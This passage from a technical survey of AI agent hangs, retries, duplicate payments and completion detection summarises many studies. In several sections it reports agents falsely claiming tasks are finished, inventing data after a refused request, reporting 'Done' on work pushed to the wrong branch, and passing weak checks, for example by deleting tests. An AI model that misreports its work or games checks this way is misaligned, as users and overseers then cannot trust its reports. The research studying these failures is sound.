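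Failed subagents were almost as difficult, with an average of 12.2. The main agent learns of these failures from a message, such as a refusal or an unusable result. The benchmark doesn't test a subagent that stays silent forever, because each subagent is limited to 40 responses and the controller eventually releases every held result. The scores therefore measure how well the main agent recovers from a visible failure, not whether it can detect one.

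Zeng and colleagues also compared this mode with one in which the main agent receives all results together after every subagent has stopped. All nine agents solved fewer tasks when results arrived one at a time, averaging 26.0% instead of 29.7%, and eight of them used more tokens. In one failed run, the main agent submitted its final answer while a subagent still had a required set of plans, and the shutdown then cancelled that subagent. This is the opposite of a hang, since the agent should have waited longer. The subagents ran separately in the two modes, so some of the difference may come from variation in their work.

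Telling the main agent to rebuild its plan after every result helped only slightly. It raised the scores of three agents by 2.6 to 3.5 points and increased the number of model calls by 7.5% to 10.2%.

### Can models judge elapsed time?

A model doesn't run while its harness waits for a tool, so it can't detect during a stall that a reply is late. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model could estimate time from the amount of text it has written, but has no such evidence for the time it spends idle. The harness therefore has to run the timer and call the model again.

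Early tests found that models were also bad at judging afterwards how long a task had taken. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) reports that GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for agent tasks that had taken ten minutes. For single responses, GPT-5 typically predicted about six times the actual duration.

Newer agents estimate elapsed time much better when their history contains timestamps. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. With the usual time information, GPT-5.6 Sol was off by a typical factor of only 1.07. Without timestamps and other clues, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the agents had evidently been reading the time from their logs rather than sensing it.

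Predicting durations is still difficult. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long 222 tasks would take, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. Single commands may be easier to predict than whole tasks. If agents also overestimate how long commands take, the timeouts they choose would rarely cut off a command that is still working, but would be slow to catch one that has hung.

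An agent with access to a clock may still not use it sensibly. When Fable 5.1 was asked to work on a question for 75 seconds, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the time. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that resumed weeks after a scheduled appointment. The agents reliably looked up the date, and some noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, but many still told the user to prepare for it.

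How the harness presents the time may matter. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports that adding the number of minutes or days since the last message barely improved most models' decisions about using tools. In the appointment study, however, the error disappeared when the harness stated that the date had passed. The tasks differ, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it favours telling a waiting agent "the reply is 20 minutes overdue" over giving it two timestamps to compare.

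## Retries that multiply

When a reply is overdue or a call returns an error, the simplest response is to send the request again. That often works, but it also adds load to a service that may be failing because it is already overloaded.

### When a second attempt can work

A retry helps if the fault is likely to be temporary. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the probability that n attempts all fail is pⁿ, so three attempts reduce a 10% failure rate to 0.1%. If a permission is missing, every attempt fails, so p is 1 and pⁿ remains 1 however many times the agent retries.

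AWS's *Retry behavior* describes how the client libraries of Amazon's cloud service distinguish these cases. (A client library is the code an application uses to send requests to a service.) The rules date from 2026, and developers still have to switch them on:

| Error | Examples | What the library does |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | Dropped connection, internal server error | Retries after at most 50 ms |
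| Throttling | Too many requests | Retries after at most 1 s |
| Not retryable | Access denied, invalid input | Returns the error immediately |

Some errors are hard to classify. A service may keep several copies of its data, and a new record takes time to reach all of them. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, points out that a request that looks wrong at one moment can therefore succeed at the next.

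### One request, 64 calls

Suppose the model, the harness and the client library each make up to four attempts, and the service is down:

```
model    requests the tool 4 times                 4
harness  runs each tool request 4 times     4 × 4 = 16
library  sends each harness call 4 times   16 × 4 = 64
```

The model's history shows four errors, but the service receives 64 requests. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on reliability, gives the same calculation for a web page, two layers of servers and a database. Amazon's example has five layers with three attempts each, for a total of 3⁵ = 243 requests.

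Retries multiply only if the fault lasts. If each attempt fails independently 10% of the time, the library sends 1.1 requests per call on average and reports an error once in 10,000 calls. The outer layers then have almost nothing to retry, so a developer can add them without noticing any extra traffic until the service goes down.

Agent frameworks offer ready-made retry layers. Google's Agent Development Kit has a plug-in that retries a failed tool up to three times, and LangChain has a similar component, as Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) note in *Same Error, Different Recovery*.

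Amazon usually retries at a single layer. In an agent, the client library is the natural place to retry after transient faults because a retry there needs no model call. Errors that require a corrected argument or a different approach should go to the model immediately, since only the model can make those changes.

Timeouts in different layers can also conflict. If the library allows four attempts of 30 seconds each and the harness times out after 60 seconds, the harness may start a new call while the library is still working on the old one. Google's remedy is for each server to pass the remaining time to the next. If a server has 30 seconds for a request and uses 7, it gives the next server 23.

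### Backoff, jitter, budgets and circuit breakers

One of Google's examples shows how retries make an overload worse. A server can handle 10,000 requests a second and rejects the rest. Clients send 10,100 new requests a second and retry each rejected one a second later. The server receives 10,100 requests in the first second, 10,200 in the second and 10,300 in the third. Clients give up on a request after ten attempts. If the server rejects requests at random, the load levels off at about 27,000 a second, so the excess over capacity grows from 1% to 170%.

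*Exponential backoff* makes a client wait longer after each failure, and *jitter* makes the wait random. The AWS libraries combine them:

delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 s, base × 2^r)

Here r is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on. The base is 0.05 seconds for transient errors and 1 second for throttling. For throttling, this gives:

| Retry | Longest wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
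| 1 | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| 2 | 2 s | 1 s |
| 3 | 4 s | 2 s |
| 4 | 8 s | 4 s |
| 5 | 16 s | 8 s |
| 6 and later | 20 s | 10 s |

By default the libraries make only three attempts, so most calls never get past the second row. The random factor spreads out retries when many clients fail together. If 100 agents hit a rate limit at the same moment, their retries arrive about 10 milliseconds apart. Without the random factor, they would all retry exactly one second later and probably hit the limit again.

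Backoff alone doesn't limit the total number of requests a client sends. Once a client reaches the maximum wait, it keeps retrying at that interval, so Amazon nearly always limits the number of attempts too.

A *retry budget* limits retries across all of a program's requests. Google suggests, for example, 60 retries a minute per process, after which the process returns failures to the caller without retrying. A talk at SREcon (2018), a conference for reliability engineers, proposed limiting retries to a share of outgoing requests, such as 10%. Each layer then sends at most 1/0.9 = 1.11 requests for each one it receives. Three such layers multiply the load by at most 1.37, compared with 64 in the example above.

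The AWS libraries limit retries with a *token bucket*. It starts with 500 tokens, and each retry after a transient error removes 14. A successful retry puts those 14 back, and a request that succeeds at the first attempt adds one. When the bucket has too few tokens for a retry, the library returns the error. AWS says the bucket begins to drain at a failure rate of about 22%, which fits attempts that fail independently. If failing requests instead fail on all three attempts, each removes 28 tokens, and the bucket drains once more than about 3.4% of requests fail.

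Each instance of the library usually has its own bucket, and separate processes don't share it. An agent that runs a new script for each attempt therefore gets a full bucket every time, just as a new copy of an agent gets a new turn count.

A *circuit breaker* stops all calls to a service, including first attempts, once errors pass a threshold. A typical one refuses calls for 30 seconds and then lets a single trial call through. If that call succeeds, normal traffic resumes. The Amazon Builders' Library favours the token bucket, because a breaker gives the program two modes of operation, which makes it harder to test, and can delay recovery. But a breaker has an advantage for agents, because the harness can tell the model that the service is unavailable, and the model can turn to other work.

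### Overloads that outlast their cause

An overload can continue after its cause has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term *metastable failure* for this. A trigger, such as a surge in traffic, pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there. Brooker (2021), an Amazon engineer, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and others had long known about such behaviour.

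*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the effect with a small model. A server can answer 35 requests per time step, and clients send 30 new ones. Clients resend each unanswered request every four steps.

With these numbers, a request waits more than four steps if over 140 others are ahead of it. If a surge leaves 100 requests in the queue, the newest waits about three steps, which is too short to trigger a retry. The server has capacity for five extra requests per step, so it clears the backlog in 20 steps.

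If the surge leaves 200 requests in the queue, the newest one waits almost six steps, and its client sends a second copy before it is answered. The server now receives at least 60 requests per step and can answer 35, so the queue keeps growing even though clients have gone back to sending 30 new requests per step. Soon the wait is long enough that clients send a third copy. The server spends much of its time answering copies of requests it has already answered.

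Limiting each client to one retry would not help, because 30 new requests and 30 retries make 60, and the server can handle only 35. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also note that a finite number of retries doesn't prevent the failure. Exponential backoff does prevent it in their model, but it makes waits longer. Another remedy is to keep retries in a separate queue and serve first attempts before them, so that the server can always answer the 30 new requests in time.

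*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identifies 21 metastable failures, some of them only plausible cases, in hundreds of public incident reports. Retries kept more than half of them going. The longest lasted just over three days. To end most of them, operators had to reduce the load, for example by dropping requests. The sample contains only outages serious enough for a public report, so it doesn't show how often retries cause smaller ones.

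These incidents date from 2011 to 2021, before today's agents, but the same thing can happen with any clients that retry. The result resembles a livelock between the clients and the server. Each agent's log would show only timeouts, so a loop detector in the harness couldn't identify the cause.

### Retry bugs in conventional software

Programmers often get retries wrong even without a language model. Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, studied 70 retry bugs that developers of eight widely used Java applications had confirmed:

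| What was wrong | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Retried a permanent error, or failed to retry a passing one | 17 |
| Had no retry where one was possible, or had disabled it | 8 |
| Retried without a delay | 10 |
| Had a missing or faulty cap on retries | 13 |
| Did not clean up or keep track of the earlier attempt, or similar | 22 |

Some retry caps didn't work. The file system HDFS stopped retrying when the number of attempts equalled a configured maximum, so with a negative maximum it never stopped. In another case, the search engine Elasticsearch treated a user's cancellation as a temporary error and kept trying to save the cancelled job's results. Hou and colleagues found similar faults in agent code, including retry loops with no limit.

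Ordinary tests seldom catch these bugs because temporary faults rarely occur during testing. Stoica and colleagues built a tool that uses GPT-4 and program analysis to find retry code, then injects errors while the existing tests run. Together with direct checks of the source code, this uncovered 109 new bugs. Nearly half of the retry code in the original 70 cases used something other than a simple loop, such as putting failed jobs back in a queue.

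### What the model does with an error

A conventional program repeats the same request. A model can also reword one that has no chance of succeeding:

```
1  upload report.pdf to /finance         → error: permission denied
2  upload ./report.pdf to /finance       → error: permission denied
3  upload report.pdf to /finance/reports → error: permission denied
```

A counter of identical calls stays at one throughout. The harness could instead count failures of the same kind from the same tool, whatever the arguments. This would stop the agent above, but it could also stop one that has permission to write to the next folder it would have tried. A low limit suits permission errors, but a higher one is better for wrong arguments because each attempt may bring the agent closer to a valid call.

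Models also make the opposite mistake and give up after a temporary fault. Woo and colleagues tested whether the way an error reaches a model affects what the model does next. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of error. The correct response was to repeat the call after a temporary fault, change the arguments if the error identified a wrong value, and stop and tell the user if the fault was permanent.

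They compared five ways of delivering the error:

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Original | The failed call and the tool's error message |
| Advice in the error | The same, plus a sentence on what to do next |
| Replacement | No failed call or error; a note with the same advice added to the user's request |
| New turn | The failed call and error, then the note in a new user message |
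| New turn only | No failed call or error; the note in a new user message |

The note states which call failed, with which arguments and error. For a passing fault, the advice says that a retry should succeed.

The first experiment used 60 invented scenarios, such as looking up a flight or a parcel. The table shows how often five of its eight models took the correct action, with the three figures standing for the original form, advice in the error and replacement:

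| Model | Repeated after a passing fault | Stopped after a permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0%, 8%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12%, 23%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42%, 78%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98%, 98%, 100% | 2%, 10%, 0% |

Most of these models stopped after any error, which is correct only when the error is permanent. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always made another call, so its perfect score on temporary errors under replacement means little. An explicit instruction not to call any tool had no effect, but a new user message after the failed call made it stop in 59 of 60 cases.

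The second experiment compared all five forms. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after permanent faults in 95% of cases with the original error, 2% with replacement and 100% with a new turn. Without the Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B results, replacement and a new turn were almost equal. A new turn is therefore the safer choice for an unknown model, but not the best for every model. On histories from real coding sessions, a new turn raised the share of correct actions by about 34 percentage points, to between 55% and 58%. These models always chose the most probable token, so the results may differ with normal sampling.

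Woo and colleagues built the new-turn form into the software that runs the model. The software has to recognise the kind of error from the text, and on the benchmark ToolMaze it gave correct advice for only 30% of explicit errors. Success on those errors still rose by 14.2 percentage points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. Advice based on the true kind of fault raised success by another 17 to 19 points, so tools that reliably label their own errors could help more than changes to how the advice is delivered. There was no gain on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet.

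The closest example to a runaway retry comes from a small test in which a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that always refused access. With the original errors, the agent made an average of 7.7 requests with Qwen3-8B and 3.8 with Qwen3-32B, and in five of twelve runs it wrote a results file with invented data. With the added message, it made one request per run, never invented data and reported the problem in all twelve runs. The test covers only six tasks, but it shows that a failed call can lead to false results as well as wasted requests.

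The advice to repeat a call is safe only if the second call does no harm. The controlled experiments used read-only tools, so a second call changed nothing.

### The payment made twice

A timeout can hide a success:

```
10:00:00  agent requests payment of invoice 114
10:00:02  service makes the payment, but its reply gets lost
10:00:30  harness reports a timeout
10:00:31  agent requests payment of invoice 114 again
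10:00:33  service makes a second payment
```

At 10:00:30 the harness can't detect whether the request or the reply got lost. Retrying is right if the request got lost, but it costs money if the reply did.

An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a customer's status to "active" is idempotent, but sending a welcome message is not. A service can make any operation idempotent by accepting an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the client attaches to the request. The service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without repeating the operation:

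```
10:00:00  pay invoice 114, key 7f3a → payment made, reply lost
10:00:31  pay invoice 114, key 7f3a → stored result, no new payment
```

Amazon's call for starting rented servers accepts such a token, so the harness can retry without finding out what happened to the first request. A numbered lease similarly removes the need to know whether an agent was slow or dead.

The key has to stay the same across all attempts. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes it as a hash of the agent, the type of action, the content of the request and a time interval. A retry would therefore get a new key if the model changed the payment reference from "Invoice 114" to "Payment for invoice 114", or if the retry fell into the next time interval. Deriving the key from the invoice number alone avoids both problems.

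### Checking before retrying

Many services don't accept such keys. Mansoor and colleagues therefore propose checking whether the action has already taken effect. After an unclear result, their wrapper around the tool works as follows:

1. It waits briefly and reads the current state, for example whether the invoice has been recorded with the right number and amount.
2. If the action is complete, it reports success.
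3. If the state is unclear, perhaps because the change isn't visible yet, it waits and checks again.
4. If the action has not taken effect, it retries with the same key.

They tested this in a simulation with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. The agent had to activate a customer and send one welcome message, or record an invoice. At the highest of three fault levels, 35% of calls timed out after reaching the service, and other faults delayed or truncated changes. There were 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method, 300 in total. In the table, the first figure is for an agent that retries without checking and the second for one with the wrapper:

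| Task | Faults | Task success | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92%, 100% | 20%, 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84%, 100% | 44%, 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64%, 100% | 72%, 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100%, 100% | 32%, 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96%, 96% | 52%, 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 96%, 100% | 76%, 20% |

The wrapper clearly reduced duplicates, although two of the six reductions narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.0502 and 0.0622). The comparison favours the wrapper, because the other agent's prompt demanded immediate retries without checks or keys. A model without that instruction might have retried more carefully. Success rates alone don't reveal the duplicates. At the highest fault level, blind retries recorded the invoice correctly in 96% of runs, but 76% of the runs contained a duplicate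 action.

The main experiment doesn't separate the effects of the checks and the keys because the wrapper combines them. Working keys should have prevented the remaining duplicates, so some repeated actions evidently got past the keys, perhaps because the model issued those actions as new operations.

A smaller comparison on the customer task suggests that the check matters more than the retry. Blind retrying succeeded in about 58% of runs, the full wrapper in 72%, and a version that checked but never retried in 80%. The check-only version also had the fewest duplicates, 20% against 28% for the full wrapper. The gap between the check-only version and the full wrapper could easily be chance.

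Checking has limits that a key doesn't. Someone has to define what a completed action looks like for each task, and a check that only looks for an invoice would accept one with the wrong amount. The first payment may also go through just after the check finds nothing, and then the retry pays again. If the service accepts no key and the agent can't read its state, the agent should report the payment's outcome as unknown, because someone who reads "failed" may pay again.

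## Finishing the work but not the run

An agent can complete a task without recognising that it has, and keep working, just as a payment can go through without the agent finding out. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and declare a task complete when it isn't.

### Two events, four outcomes

| | Agent declares completion | Agent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | Finished run | Missed stop |
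| Goal not reached | Premature stop | Unfinished run |

If an agent finishes its task but doesn't stop, the run hangs, because no further step can make progress. The extra steps can also spoil the result. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs for blind users, describes an agent that created the requested new sheet in Excel, didn't signal that it was done, and kept adding sheets.

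*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls this error a "termination miss" and defines it as any activity after the agent has produced its final answer. A harness can check for such activity from the log alone. The definition doesn't fit the Excel case, though, because that agent never gave a final answer.

A run that hasn't completed its task may still be making progress, may have hung, or may have ended with an honest report of failure, which is the best ending when the agent can't do the task.

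### Stopping too early

Some premature stops are easy to spot. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run by Qwen3.7-Max that ended after four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent had written a hypothesis and said it was ready for the next instruction, but it had not run any experiments.

Some failures look like finished work. In a session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item. The agent reported that all 10 items were complete, but the feature then failed because a database column was missing.

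Claims of completion deserve more suspicion than admissions of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared the final reports of agents that build other agents with the record of their work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial work or failure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may cause false claims of completion. On easy tasks, agents that report completion have usually done the work, so training can reward the report without distinguishing it from the work. On hard tasks, agents can still report completion easily even though the work is harder to do. The study didn't test this explanation.

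### Scoring the two events separately

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in simulated homes. It tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks, such as finding an object that is out of view or opening a refrigerator. At each step the agent receives one first-person image, with no signal that its last action worked. The agent can end a run only by submitting a report. Otherwise the run continues until the agent makes too many invalid moves or reaches the step limit, which is 5 to 40 steps depending on the type of task.

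A program compares the report with the hidden state of the simulated home. One score counts the runs that reached the goal, and a second counts only those that also ended with a correct report. The table shows seven of the ten models that the paper examines in detail, with counts per 1,000 runs:

| Model | Goal reached | Reached and correctly reported | Reached, no report | False claims of success |
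|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 4 | 225 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 467 | 378 | 72 | 165 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 17 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 201 | 49 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 392 | 189 | 166 | 153 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 247 | 4 | 302 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 15 | 650 |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal about equally often, but InternVL failed to report half of its successes. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving. When agents reported correctly, they did so within one or two steps on average, so they tended to recognise the goal quickly or not at all.

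Across the ten models, 601 (16%) of the 3,805 runs that reached the goal ended without a report. False claims of success were about four times as common, at 2,574. For each model, at least 65% of these false claims came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Claude Sonnet 4 rarely finished a task without reporting it, but only because it submitted a report in 92% of all runs, whether or not it had done the task.

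Some of the missed stops are understandable. More than a third of the successes that InternVL lost were in tasks that only required the agent to click on a visible object and report within five steps. Clicking doesn't change the image, so the agent has no evidence that it hit the right object.

### What narrowed the gap

Chen, Fang and colleagues then told the agents after each action whether an object was too far away or an obstacle blocked the path. For Qwen3.6-27B, this narrowed the gap between goals reached and goals correctly reported from 8.9 to 4.8 percentage points. InternVL ran into far fewer obstacles, but its share of correctly reported successes rose by only 1.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4's share of runs with false reports fell by 23 points, but its share of runs that ended without a report rose by 8.5 points, and its correctly reported successes hardly increased.

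Reasoning before each action made a larger difference for Qwen3-VL-32B. The reasoning version reached the goal less often (30.7% versus 39.2%) but correctly reported success more often (26.4% versus 18.9%), so the gap between the two rates fell from 20.3 to 4.3 points. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the study doesn't explain the change. Removing two warnings against claiming success too readily had little effect on the 20 open-weight configurations tested.

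The researchers also calculated what would have happened if every run had ended with a report of "success". InternVL's score would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1%, while eight of the ten models would have scored lower. The losses come from tasks where the agent must report an object's state, such as whether a microwave is open, because "success" is never the right answer. On all other tasks the forced report cannot lower the score, because a false claim of success scores the same as no claim, though the difference would matter to a user who relies on the report.

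### Newer models

Missed stops were rarer in *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that control a simulated two-armed robot by writing code. Across nine combinations of model and harness, only 9 of 184 successful attempts ended without a claim. GPT-6 Astra correctly reported 54 of its 55 successes. It admitted 14 of its 20 failures, claimed success in 3 and reached a limit in the other 3. Using the harness that most of the models shared, Claude Opus 5 claimed success in 13 of its 38 failures.

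Newer models can still be slow to declare a task complete. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, required customer-service agents to label each reply with the stage the task had reached. GPT-6 Astra's labels were always right in the middle of a task, but only 48% were right once the task was complete. The rest named an earlier stage. (These figures ignore a formatting error that made all its labels invalid under the strict rules.) Many such errors by the newer models came before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved. Waiting for confirmation is reasonable, even if the benchmark's database already counts the task as complete.

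### A protocol that no run completed

Since agents' claims are unreliable, a harness can demand evidence before it accepts them. LoopSkill, the control layer mentioned earlier, does this in several stages:

1. A controller agent registers the assignment and sends it to a worker agent.
2. The worker writes a patch and files a report containing a hash of that exact patch.
3. A program called the gateway checks that the assignment, patch and report belong together.
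4. A reviewer agent judges the same patch, and the gateway checks the review.
5. The scheduled process that keeps the work going is paused, and the gateway records the job as finished.

Zhao and colleagues compared LoopSkill with an ordinary coding agent and with a simpler pair of worker and reviewer. The limit of 1,800 seconds per task included the time each system spent on its own procedures:

| System | Correct patches | Runs scored |
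|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 14 | 20 |
| Worker and reviewer | 11 | 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 | 19 |

LoopSkill solved no task that either of the other systems failed. The evidence is limited because the researchers cut the study from 140 planned runs to 60 after seeing early results.

Of LoopSkill's 19 unfinished runs, eight failed because the patch and report didn't meet the gateway's requirements, six because of faulty setup or identifiers, three while trying to recover a lost message, and two because of a startup error or a forbidden file access. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the language model had too much clerical work. It had to copy identifiers, choose between several hashes and fill in forms with exact field names. They propose that ordinary code should do all this and leave the model to read the problem, write the patch and respond to the review, but they haven't tested this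 version. They also didn't measure how many bad results the gateway would have let through, so the study doesn't show how much the strict protocol helped.

### Why many likely steps make an unlikely whole

If a run has n independent steps and passes each with probability p, it passes all of them with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step run has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing every step.

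| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

A designer who adds one more check sees that the step nearly always works, but may not notice how often the whole chain fails. If failures were independent, 95% of runs would complete all 20 steps with one retry per step. But a model that has misunderstood which hash to use will probably send the wrong one again.

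This arithmetic alone doesn't explain LoopSkill's result. If each run had a 36% chance of finishing, the chance of all 19 failing would be about 1 in 4,600. Some steps must have been much less reliable than 95%, and the failures cluster around a few of them. Repairing those steps would probably help more than shortening the whole protocol.

### Loose and strict completion rules

The loosest common rule ends a run when the model says it is done or stops calling tools. Under this rule, every false claim of completion in the household tasks ends the run. LoopSkill's rule is extremely strict, and no run satisfied it.

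In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues compared a harness that required an explicit completion marker with one that ended the run when the model made no tool call. The task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower with the marker. In that version, 22.7% of runs ended because the marker was missing, and only 1.6% because the agent claimed completion too early. The two versions also had different instructions, so the marker may not account for the whole difference.

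However, a strict rule doesn't have to prevent completion. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested a rule that requires the agent to submit a certificate linking each part of its answer to a recorded tool result. A program checks the links and recalculates any derived values. If a check fails, the program returns the reason and the agent can continue.

Liu compared this rule with three others, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Half of the 132 runs under each rule started with the necessary evidence already collected, and half started with some of it missing:

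| Who approves the ending | Premature stops (of 66) | Finished work held back (of 66) | Supported completions (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient critic | 47 | 0 | 84 |
| Lenient critic with one recovery attempt | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model that reads the whole log | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Certificate checker | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The certificate checker eliminated premature stops without reducing supported completions. It did so mainly by turning false completions into unfinished runs, since 35 of its runs never produced an acceptable answer within the four-decision limit. An unfinished run is usually better for the user than a false completion, provided that the harness reports that the run did not finish.

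The test favours the certificate because the tasks are artificial and have exactly specified answers. Still, the test suggests that strictness itself wasn't LoopSkill's problem. Liu's agents had to get one document right and learned why it was rejected, whereas LoopSkill's agents had to get a series of requests right.

### When the harness can check the goal

If a program can check the goal, the harness could end the run when the check passes, without asking the agent. In the household tasks, this would eliminate missed stops and raise InternVL's score from 17.4% to 39.9%, the share of runs in which it reached the goal. But the simulator tracks the complete state of the home, while a harness in ordinary use usually has only a test that somebody wrote.

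Such a test may check the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong branch and reported "Done", though the pull request the user wanted updated hadn't changed.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) identifies two ways in which a sensible-looking check can accept anything. First, it can pass when the work is missing, as "no test fails" does if the agent deletes all the tests. Second, it can rely on a value supplied by the agent it is judging. In their own published catalogue, the researchers found 47 checks with the first flaw, all of which had passed review. After repairs, the checks rejected all 209 deliberately damaged results but accepted 23.3% of results damaged in a new way.

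An agent that can keep retrying is more likely to get a bad result past a weak check. If the check wrongly accepts 5% of bad results, independently each time, an agent that submits ten bad results has a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a language model as a second judge can't increase false acceptances if both must approve. The second judge can increase false rejections, however. In Liu's study, the model that read the whole log held back 21 of 66 finished runs.

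A check can also pass before the work is finished. A coding agent's tests may pass while its temporary debugging code is still in the program, and a harness that ends the run immediately would leave that code there. The harness could instead notify the agent that the check has passed and allow a few more steps to clean up.

Open-ended tasks may have no reliable check, and if the goal is impossible, even a perfect check never passes. In both cases, only a limit is certain to end the run.

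## Whether a hang is a harmless failure, and a neglected one

An agent that deletes the wrong database has done damage, while one that hangs has only failed to finish. This makes hangs look harmless, and the argument for that view has four premises:

1. The agent does nothing wrong while it hangs.
2. Someone notices.
3. Stopping the run ends the problem.
4. The only loss is time.

All four premises hold in one common case. A developer asks a coding agent to repair a test, sees it read the same two files over and over, and presses Stop after ten minutes. The agent has changed nothing, so the developer can start again. The premises are less likely to hold when an agent can change things outside its own workspace, when nobody is watching, or when other people and programs depend on it.

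### The accounting agent

One counterexample comes from a financial company whose agent reconciled discrepancies in the company's ledger and could read and change its billing databases. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes the case to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report by Google's security company. The agent came across a corrupted null (a marker for a missing value), the tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. There was no attacker. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, gives the same sum in the headline.

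This was a runaway retry, and it lost money and transactions as well as time. Someone noticed within the hour, but that was far too late. The agent made more than four calls a second and spent over $800 a minute, so it would have spent about $12,500 before even a 15-minute alert reached an engineer.

An agent that waits for each answer before making the next call could hardly keep up that pace. Many of the calls probably ran in parallel, in which case a limit on the agent's turns might have let thousands through. Churchill doesn't explain how the agent disrupted the transactions. It may have written wrong entries, locked records or overloaded the database, and each would need a different remedy.

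### Correct actions, too many times

Whether a hang does damage depends partly on what the agent keeps doing in the meantime:

| Kind of hang | What continues | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Calls that succeed | Costs, duplicate messages or orders |
| Runaway retry | Calls that fail or seem to fail | Costs, duplicate actions, an overloaded service |
| Livelock | Changes that undo each other | Costs, overwritten work |
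| Deadlock | Nothing | Files or records that others can't use |
| Stall | Nothing | The same, and missed deadlines |

Suppose an agent sends a customer a payment reminder, checks for a reply, finds none and repeats this every 30 seconds, sending 120 reminders an hour. The first reminder was correct and the rest are identical, so a filter that examines each action separately would approve them all. But "at most one reminder per customer per day" is a safety property, and the agent violates it with the second message. A hang can therefore cause a safety failure even if each action would be acceptable on its own.

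Repeated reading can do damage too, because services limit how many requests an account may send. DZone's *I watched an AI agent fabricate 47000 in expenses* describes an agent that called an outside service until it hit the rate limits. The company's other programs shared the connection, and its checkout was down for 90 minutes on a Friday afternoon. This is one practitioner's anecdote, but the mechanism is ordinary, since the provider can't easily distinguish the agent's requests from the checkout's if both use the same account.

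### Harm from an agent that does nothing

A waiting agent can block others without making a single call. Here an agent changes a customer's record in a database and then asks a manager for approval before making the change final:

```
09:00  agent changes the record, which locks it
09:00  agent asks a manager for approval     → waits
09:01  checkout needs the same record        → waits
09:02  another checkout request needs it     → waits
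```

Suppose 20 requests a minute need the locked record and the database accepts 100 connections. If each waiting request keeps its connection, all 100 are in use after five minutes. New requests then fail even if they concern other customers. The agent has done nothing since 09:00, and its own log shows only an unanswered question.

Killing the agent helps in this case, because a database normally cancels an unfinished change when the connection closes. But a lock without an expiry time, such as a lock file, can outlast the agent that took it. A killed agent may also leave a job half done. If it had marked an invoice as paid but hadn't sent the payment, the accounts are wrong, and someone has to find out how far it got. The third premise holds only if stopping a run also releases everything the run holds and leaves its work in a consistent state.

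### When nobody notices

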